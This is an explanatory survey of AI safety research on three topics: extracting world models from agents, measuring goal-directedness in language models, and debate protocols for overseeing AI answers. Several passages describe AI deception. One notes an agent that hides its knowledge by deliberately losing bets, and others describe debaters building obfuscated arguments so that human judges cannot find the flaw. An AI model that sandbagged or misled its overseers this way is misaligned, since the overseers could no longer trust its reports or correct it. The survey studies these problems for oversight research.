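In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act on their environment and face new goals, while the way the environment responds to actions stays the same. The setting is reinforcement learning without the reward, with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities P of moving to each next state after each action. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of P.

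A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of *n* simple goals that must be met in order has depth *n*. A composite goal is met by completing any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has failure rate δ at depth *n* if, for every composite goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

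The theorem says that for any *n* above 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For goals of depth 201, a failure rate of 0.1 and a transition that happens half the time, the bound is √(0.5/180), or about 0.053. The table compares this with other cases.

| Goal depth | Failure rate | True probability | Largest error |
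|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 201 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.158 |
| 1,801 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0105 |

An agent that fails 90% of the time still needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the error can be larger than the probability, so an agent can meet the premise without having learned that a one-in-a-hundred event is possible. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn rare transitions. This matters for safety because many serious accidents are rare.

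### Reading the model out of the policy

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. For example, a robot might stand in front of a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is to push the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens, and its first move determines which bet it takes. If it pushes first, which doesn't count towards the ten, the door must open at most *k* times. If it waits first, the door must open more than *k* times.

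We raise *k* one step at a time from 0 and watch the robot's opening move. At *k* = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has 35%, so the best robot waits. At *k* = 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it pushes. Because it switched at 7 out of 10, we estimate that the door opens 70% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may accept a bet with as little as half the chance of the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

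Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching and pushing the closed door and one for the outcome. Ten pushes plus the opening move make a goal of depth 21. More pushes give a finer estimate, so accuracy improves with depth. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with 500 training steps and depth 10 to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked when the average failure rate was low.

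The experiment tests the method for reading a model out of an agent, not the claim that general agents need a model, because these agents already planned with a learned one. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' learned models. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

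### How much the premises exclude

The proof uses only a small set of the goals of a given depth, so requiring the agent to do well on all of them is stricter than necessary. But those goals are odd, such as making a door open at most six times in ten. A developer has no reason to train a robot to do this, and competence at useful tasks doesn't guarantee competence at odd ones.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that this reflects a real limit for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. If all the actions in a state lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, every choice is optimal whatever those probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't reveal them. A myopic agent's success therefore doesn't prove that it has a world model, though it may have one.

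The proof also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment. Nearly every real system has only a partial view, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what such an agent would have to learn about the hidden variables to be equally flexible. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which cites both world-model papers, studies robust decision-making under uncertainty.

The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy encodes enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues say they draw no conclusion about whether the agent uses that information to plan, or about what it knows in a deeper sense. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, though no part of it would look like a simulation of the world.

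### Safety and capability

A common fear is that black-box agents will become competent in environments that people can't model. Several safety proposals need a model of the environment, for instance to check a plan before an agent carries it out, or to apply formal definitions of harm and deception. If the theorem applies, people can extract this model from the agent, and it becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, where Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking to matter most.

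The extraction method is far from usable. The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, few enough for a computer to query one at a time. An environment described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, too many to query this way, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that hides what it knows by deliberately losing some of the bets, because doing so breaks the premise.

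A supervisor would often want to know the agent's beliefs, including the false ones. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers these beliefs if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. This version of the result assumes that the agent has a model, which the main theorem is meant to prove.

For capability, they conclude that there is no "model-free" way to train general agents that avoids the difficulty of learning how the world works. They see this as a reason to build agents with explicit models. It also limits what training can achieve, since an agent that generalises widely is at least as hard to produce as an accurate model of its environment. It may also explain why training on narrow tasks can produce broad skills, since a model learned for some goals would serve for others.

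The two theorems differ in how much an agent must know. Adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge than handling every new goal in a fixed environment, because only adapting requires the agent to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

Richens and colleagues stress capability. Besides limitations, their discussion covers four topics. One is safety, and the other three concern what general agents require and can do. The 2024 paper likewise gives more space to transfer learning and causal discovery than to designing safe systems. In its slides, however, the working group describes itself as working on the safety of advanced AI and argues that a robust agent has the causal knowledge needed to understand harm and manipulation.

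### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

By 2025 members of the group were running experiments on commercial language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures, including one that Everitt had co-written, largely equated it with success at the task. A weak model can try hard and fail, and a strong one can succeed at half effort. Their score is

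(actual result − result of random actions) / (result at full use of capability − result of random actions)

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would give 19 cm, and the model builds an 18 cm tower, the score is ¾.

The hard part is estimating how well a model would do if it used its full capability. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% each time. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 tower choices with errors of that size. In other tasks, models divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and built those towers while 20% of the moves went wrong at random.

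The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most of the tested models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure more than once, but measured each block only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below its full capability.

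The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the score assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short subtasks. If it doesn't, its estimated capability is too low and its score too high. The score also counts only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to give short answers may lose points for pursuing that goal too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train models to raise the score, which might increase the risk they want to monitor.

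*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the problem that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. It tests the model's behaviour and also probes its internal representations. Both studies are empirical. The 2025 paper's definition doesn't depend on its experiments, but its main claim is about how existing models behave.

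### Who paid

Company salaries paid for most of this work. *Discovering Agents* has six authors, four of them at DeepMind. Matt MacDermott was at Imperial College London, and Sebastian Farquhar was at Oxford but had begun the work while at DeepMind. DeepMind also publicized the work on its website. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explained the results there and presented them as a way to check the diagrams used in safety analysis.

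Both world-model papers list Google DeepMind as the only affiliation. The 2024 paper's acknowledgements thank colleagues and name no grant. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists it among its papers and notes that it received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The goal-directedness paper was again a joint project, with four authors at Google DeepMind, one at the University of Chicago and two at the non-profit SaferAI.

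## Debate as a proof system

Debate is a proposed method for helping a person reward an answer without knowing whether it is right, which tests of an agent's incentives or world model don't help with. In the game that Irving and colleagues defined at OpenAI in 2018, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by playing against each other, as Go programs do.

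A debate follows one line of argument, and the judge can trust it only if each agent would have raised a better point had there been one. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches, prices or other destinations such as Hawaii.

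The proposal therefore depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for real debates, but use complexity theory to describe an idealised setting in which honesty wins.

### From one adviser to two

They replace the person with a polynomial-time checking procedure H. The agents may compute for as long as they like. What H can settle depends on who helps it:

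| Who helps the judge | Question *q* has the answer "yes" if | Class | Matching training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(*q*) accepts | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| One adviser | there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two debaters, one statement each | there is an *x* such that for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
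| Two debaters, polynomially many statements | there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂, and so on, and H accepts | PSPACE | Longer games |

A single adviser can prove that some numbers on a list add up to 1,000 by pointing them out, but if no selection does, there is no known short proof the adviser can always give. Debate addresses this by adding an opponent who would point out such a selection if one existed, so the opponent's failure to do so is evidence that there is none.

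For example, suppose Alice picks *x*, Bob picks *y*, and then Alice picks *z*, each 0 or 1. The judge accepts if *y* and *z* differ, unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, in which case it always rejects.

| *x* (Alice) | *y* (Bob) | *z* = 0 (Alice) | *z* = 1 (Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | reject | accept |
| 0 | 1 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | reject | accept |
| 1 | 1 | accept | reject |

The question is whether there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* that the judge accepts. Alice chooses *z* last, so she wins any row that contains an "accept", which is every row except *x* = 0, *y* = 1. Bob can win by picking 1 if she opens with 0, but if she opens with 1, she wins whatever he does. So the answer is yes, and Alice wins the debate with perfect play. The judge has to evaluate only one of the eight outcomes, for example 1, 1, 0. If the judge also required *x* and *y* to differ,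 Bob could always win by copying Alice's first move, and the answer would be no.

A debate with 100 moves and two options per move has about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, but the judge evaluates only one. With optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, and the proof takes only a few lines because every such question can be written as a two-player game of this form. It can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can search every possible debate using a polynomial amount of memory.

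A debate can expose a false claim by narrowing the dispute to a step that the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also give the count up to 50, and she correctly says 15, which commits her to 11 primes between 51 and 100. Bob knows that there are 10, so he disputes that half. Alice splits it again, and after six splits in all she is claiming that 91 is prime. The judge tests that one number, finds that it is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The same method works for simulating a physical process. Alice gives the state halfway through, Bob chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

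Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. They point out that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They also give an example they expected to leave readers uneasy, in which two agents might argue about a proof thousands of pages long and narrow the dispute to a single inference whose terms the judge has never seen. The judge could check that the conclusion follows from the agreed premises without understanding any of it.

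### A judge nobody can write down

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins can settle any PSPACE question by interrogating a single untrusted prover. This appears to make the second debater unnecessary.

However, the judge in Shamir's proof needs the code of the computation under dispute, because the proof turns that code into algebra. Nobody has such code for human judgment, so theorists model it as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the oracle to represent other things that a model can consult but not inspect, such as search results or a camera.

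A theorem "relativises" if it stays true when everyone involved may query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but the debate theorem does. The judge in a debate only has to evaluate H on one line of play, so the theorem holds whether H is a program or a person.

Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, each of which needs a lawyer's opinion, and one of them is harmful. If a single prover claims that all of them are fine, a judge who has the lawyer read 100 passages at random will find the harmful one only 1% of the time. An opponent who can predict the lawyer's opinions can point to the harmful passage, so the lawyer has to read only that one.

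Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. A single prover does better when no single passage can decide the outcome, and they construct single-prover protocols for such cases and for oracles with a simple algebraic form. For example, if a contract fails only when at least 1% of its passages are bad, 300 random checks find a bad one 95% of the time. Their method wouldn't protect against errors in a contract that a single misplaced comma can ruin.

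### The image experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues experimented with images of handwritten digits. Both agents saw the whole image. One had to claim the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small network trained on a few random pixels per image. The honest agent won if the judge preferred the true digit.

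| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can switch digits | Honest wins if the liar must commit to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Committing matters because a liar who can change the story can choose a different lie in response to each move. To make the test hard, the researchers played all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. Most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9, probably because the agents could reveal only inked pixels. An honest agent could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

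The experiment is a reasonable test of the debate game but not of training, because the agents hadn't learned to debate. They chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. This search approximates perfect play. Neither agent could make a false statement, since every revealed pixel was real. The agents had an advantage over the judge because they saw more, whereas debate is meant for agents that reason better. The judge was a neural network, so the results don't show what would persuade a person.

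The researchers also built a website on which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. In informal games they found lying extremely difficult, and they left formal tests for later.

### Human debates at OpenAI

OpenAI took up those tests the following year. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research from the second half of 2019 on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts. The experiments that followed used physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. To qualify, a hired judge had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

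Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make a vague statement early on and decide later what it had meant. The researchers countered this with cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, which doesn't know how the debate goes afterwards. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and a debater who has shifted position will contradict the copy. Saving a copy is easy with an AI model. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

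When debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which certainly contains an error, though neither debater knows where. This trick remained possible under every change to the rules.

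They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Bob wants to defend a false claim F. He picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and offers two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F, so one of them must be wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, and if A is false, claim 1 is wrong. Alice knows that F is false but can't tell which claim to attack. Bob can then split each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Alice's chance of guessing it is less than 0.1%, and almost any claim the judge checks will be true.

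The judge can't simply distrust such arguments, because some honest ones look the same. A correct argument may also have a thousand essential steps, and a dishonest critic can claim that it contains a mistake without saying where. In both cases, one side defends a long argument, the other disputes it, and every step the judge samples looks sound.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored, though a fast test shows that it isn't prime. A liar who says it is prime can choose a number X and make two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. An opponent who could always tell which claim was false could keep halving the range until they found the factors, which is thought to be infeasible.

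The researchers don't expect this particular lie to succeed, since an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the test. The physics debates worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, including problems about melting icebergs and a ball on a string. An expert may sense that such an argument takes an odd route, but this sense comes from solving many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. The evidence comes from one project's problems, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

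The problem undermines the 2018 proof's premise that debaters have unlimited computing power. An unlimited Alice would check all 1,024 claims and point to the false one. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to be unlimited, but they had hoped that a model's own concepts would let it navigate an enormous argument without writing it out. They concluded that this was too optimistic, and that a judge can trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with the computing power they have. In complexity terms, this shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, a class like NP except that the checker may toss coins and occasionally err.

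A reader of the post suggested that both sides write out their whole arguments so each can quote the other's mistakes. The answer in the comments was that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write down.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned a version of that suggestion into a theorem about doubly-efficient debate. One debater, A, argues that the answer is yes, and the other, B, argues that it is no. The protocol must meet its own versions of completeness and soundness:

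- Completeness: if the answer is yes, an honest A convinces the judge with a probability above ½, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, an honest B keeps A's chance of convincing the judge below ½, whatever A does.

The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation, but the honest debater is limited to polynomial time and the judge to far less. This formalizes the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

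Suppose everyone agrees on a procedure of T steps, some of which ask for a human opinion. With cross-examination, the protocol is short:

1. A writes out a transcript of all T steps, predicting the answer wherever the procedure asks for a human opinion.
2. B names one step that it believes is wrong.
3. The judge reads only the entries which that step depends on and checks it, with at most one question to a person. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins otherwise.

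If A is honest, every step is correct and B has no error to point out. If A's final answer is wrong, the transcript must contain at least one wrong step, which B finds by carrying out the procedure itself and comparing the results. Cross-examination lets the judge read individual entries in the transcript without reading the rest.

For a procedure of a million steps in which questions to a person are 1,000 symbols long, the costs are roughly these, leaving out constant factors:

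| Who | Work | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| An honest debater | T log T | 20 million steps |
| The judge | question length × log T | 20,000 steps |
| People | at most one opinion | 1 |

Without cross-examination, the debaters can use the halving method from the primes example. The judge then has to read a snapshot of the procedure's whole memory at each split, which means about 20 snapshots for a million-step procedure.

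An obfuscated argument can't succeed here because B can check every step in the transcript. Claims such as "this number has no prime factor below X" are not allowed as steps, since no person could confirm them on sight.

A can also propose a solution rather than just carry out a given procedure. For example, if asked whether caffeine helps students learn, A could write a research plan, justify it, and then carry it out. The procedure is then to check the justification line by line and follow the plan. The theorem still holds, and the honest debaters stay efficient once A has produced the plan.

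During training, the debaters predict human opinion from what they have already learned, so only the judge's questions take up people's time. After training, nobody asks a person, and the user trusts A's answer unless B objects.

### When human judges disagree

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle as random. It answers yes to each question with some probability, which represents the share of people who would say yes. The 2018 paper had left randomness as an open problem. A liar could choose the outcome of each coin toss so that every step looked plausible but the overall result was extremely unlikely.

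In their solution, the debaters toss the coin together. At each step A states the probability of a yes, and each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. They keep the fractional part of the sum, and the entry is yes if it is no larger than A's probability. Neither debater can bias the outcome if the other's number is truly random. B can stop the debate at any step and challenge the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with that probability.

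In the caffeine example, A might leave out a study and say that three in four people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters examine the study. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three in four.

Small lies can still add up. Suppose a contract passes only if raters approve all 100 of its passages, and they approve each one 99% of the time. The contract passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If A overstates each approval rate by 0.9 percentage points, claiming 99.9%, the calculated probability rises to about 0.90, and a contract that would probably fail appears likely to pass.

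The theorem therefore needs a stability condition. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K*δ. In the contract example, a change of 0.009 changes the final probability by 0.54, so *K* must be at least 60. If the answer depended on one randomly chosen passage, the same change would change the final probability by only 0.009, and *K* could be about 1.

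The number of human opinions grows with *K*² but doesn't depend on *T*, the length of the procedure, so the protocol saves effort only if *K*² grows more slowly than *T*. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repeated debates can raise. But the constant factor is so large that, with the numbers in the published protocol, one challenge takes about 20 million human opinions when *K* is 1. Nobody could run the protocol that way, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing how the number of opinions grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof, with different constants, for the proof-checking program Lean to verify, mostly to learn how to use Lean.

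### What the protocol leaves out

The theorem applies only to answers that a person could have verified by reading a transcript of feasible length. This excludes much of what makes advanced AI useful, because a model may recognise a good answer from patterns in its training data without reasoning that a person could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides for the paper list obfuscated arguments as future work, along with questions that people systematically get wrong. The theorem covers judges who disagree at random, but if most people share a mistake, debaters are rewarded for defending it. The theorem also assumes that debaters can predict human opinion very accurately.

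A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), addresses the limit on length. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only another model could judge, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. The full transcript would have a million steps. An apparent shortcut is for A to write only the 1,000-step version and expand the single step that B disputes, for a total of 2,000 steps.

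Unfortunately, this reintroduces the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the short version can contain claims that neither debater can check. For example, A can argue that a composite number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. B knows that at least one claim is false but not which, and would have to search every range.

One possible remedy is for B to multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of A about the result. If the copy claims to know that a range contains no factor when B knows that it does, B has caught it lying. This works only if B can create problems with a known solution that A can't distinguish from the real ones. For some problems, creating such an example is as hard as solving the original. A commenter pointed out that the copy could also say it doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and Irving's side of the discussion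 had no way to formalise the assumption that the created problems are as hard as the real ones, and mentioned a better protocol to come. That protocol appeared in 2025 as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. UK AISI's list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, still describes all existing protocols as insufficient in at least some way.

### Who paid

The 2018 paper came from OpenAI, which announced the idea on its website that May and released the cat-and-dog game to the public. Work on debate then continued in the company's Reflection team, led by Irving. His slides *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) show Reflection as one of four safety teams, alongside Clarity, Foresight and Robustness.

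A group within that team ran the human experiments in 2019. Besides staff time, the later debates needed a web interface, contractors and hired judges, so OpenAI funded more than theoretical work. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Beth Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI a few months after the post on obfuscated arguments.

Google DeepMind funded the paper on doubly-efficient debate by paying its authors' salaries, and the acknowledgements list no outside grant. The company hosts the Lean proof in its public code repository. Irving says in *Why I joined AISI* that he led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. He had left for the UK government by the time the paper appeared at ICML in July 2024.

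## Debate with limited debaters and a limited judge

Doubly-efficient debate requires one debater to write out the whole argument. For a large software change, that would mean documentation answering every objection to every line in advance. Breaking a claim into sub-claims and debating only one of them takes much less work but makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Since 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, UK AISI and several universities have looked for rules that allow this shortcut and still defeat such arguments.

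### A debater who only has to estimate

In the older protocols, Bob had to say which of Alice's sub-claims was false. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives him an easier job. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. He opens with the probability that the answer is yes, and then each round goes as follows:

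1. Alice predicts whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. If these new probabilities disagree with his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the size of the discrepancy. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses it.
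4. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and Alice's payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes grow each round.

Code review works similarly. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a tangled function, but can estimate how likely the function is to be correct and ask for tests. An author who can't supply them has to accept a low estimate.

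The smallest version has one round of sub-claims. Alice's claim holds only if ten sub-claims are all true. The stakes are 0.01 for Bob's opening estimate, 0.1 for the consistency check and 1 for the person's judgment.

Suppose one of the ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. If Bob had to name it, he would be right one time in ten. Instead, he gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and says that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim then has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from checking them. She must then pick a sub-claim and bet that 90% is too low or too high. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero.

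Now suppose that all ten are true and Alice knows it. If Bob agrees from the start, she collects 0.01 for the opening. If he bluffs with the same 90% estimates, she bets that one estimate is too low and gains 0.1, so he loses more by bluffing than by being honest.

### Why the argument has to be stable

The stakes in this example rise tenfold each time. If they only doubled, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, Alice's average rewards would be different:

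| Situation | Stakes rise tenfold | Stakes double |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is right, Bob agrees | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Alice is right, Bob bluffs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alice is wrong, nobody can find the flaw | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, Bob does better by bluffing. He can deny a true claim outright while being only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim, and the final stake is too small to offset what he gains.

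The stakes therefore have to match how fast errors grow from the sub-claims to the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ*ε. An argument that needs ten sub-claims to all be true has *ρ* = 10, since a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The protocol multiplies the stakes by *ρ* in each round.

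*ρ* is much smaller when a conclusion has more supporting evidence than it needs. If a claim follows from a majority of three pieces of evidence, and all three are true, then overturning it requires two of them to fail, so *ρ* is 1.5. Ten levels of such claims have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 claims at the bottom, but 1.5¹⁰ is only about 58. *ρ* to the power of the depth roughly determines how many debates are needed before training gets a useful signal.

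The ordinary way to check a computation, by repeatedly splitting the transcript in half, gains nothing. Both halves must be right, so *ρ* is 2, and a million steps need 20 splits, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million again. Long mathematical proofs have the same problem, and the paper suggests that debaters could hand the mathematical parts to a proof-checking program such as Lean and keep debate for fuzzier claims.

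Only the protocol's usefulness depends on whether arguments are stable. If Alice has a true but fragile argument, she loses on average, and the protocol rejects a correct answer. A false argument gains her almost nothing, whether or not it is stable.

### What the theorem promises

The hard part of the proof is showing that Bob can always find suitable probabilities without much more computing power than Alice. The proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test built from Alice's own abilities can tell his probabilities from the truth, they are adjusted to defeat that test. Each adjustment makes measurable progress, so the process ends after a limited number of adjustments. Alice then can't bet successfully against Bob's final probabilities, because a winning bet would itself be such a test.

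Nobody can run this construction, since every adjustment requires knowing the truth. The theorem shows that a good Bob of moderate size exists, but training would have to find him. His size also depends heavily on the number of sub-claims per round. For *q* sub-claims, it contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

The guarantee has two further limits:

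- It is an average over a distribution of questions. Alice may still be wrong on a few of them, and the judge's verdict in a single debate proves little.
- It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, a concept from economics in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice commits first, because the construction of Bob works only against a fixed Alice. In practice, developers would update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

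In every equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if she almost always knows the answers to her own sub-claims and almost always has a stable argument. With *ρ* = 4 and a depth of 3, a 95% guarantee allows each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600, which is a strict requirement for messy questions. But developers could tell if training hasn't worked, because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold.

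*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) originally let Bob's estimate for each sub-claim depend on the truth of the previous ones. The stability condition applied to those conditional estimates, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead, and joined the paper as co-authors. The corrected text is dated July 2026.

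### Beth Barnes's reservation

In a comment under the June 2025 post, Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Her problem had been how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The new protocol roughly does this with unstable arguments, and Barnes said it doesn't solve the examples in her original post.

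She saw two ways around the problem. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, for instance because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for whatever they know. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any paired texts. Alternatively, a better protocol might recognise when debaters could find a flaw if one existed, even in a long and fragile argument.

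Irving agreed and said UK AISI hoped to support more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments, since recent years' experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether her doubt was that the theorem shows only that a small Bob exists. The corrected paper kept its title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

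Barnes is right about the original problem. The theorem shifts the difficulty to the empirical question of how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already left open in the post whether most questions have such arguments.

One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same abilities, as when they are copies of one model, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating every cheerful claim as probable. Irving called this a big issue, because a biased judge can spoil the result even if somebody checks the entire argument. He was thinking of companies that plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, where people would love to believe that a new scheme works.

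### Picking sub-claims at random

In October 2026, three of the same researchers and Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer for every sub-claim. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks one sub-claim at random and continues the debate there. He never has to know which sub-claim is false. When the debate reaches its last question, a person answers it, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

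Suppose Alice's research paper relies on a modelling assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of picking a false one.

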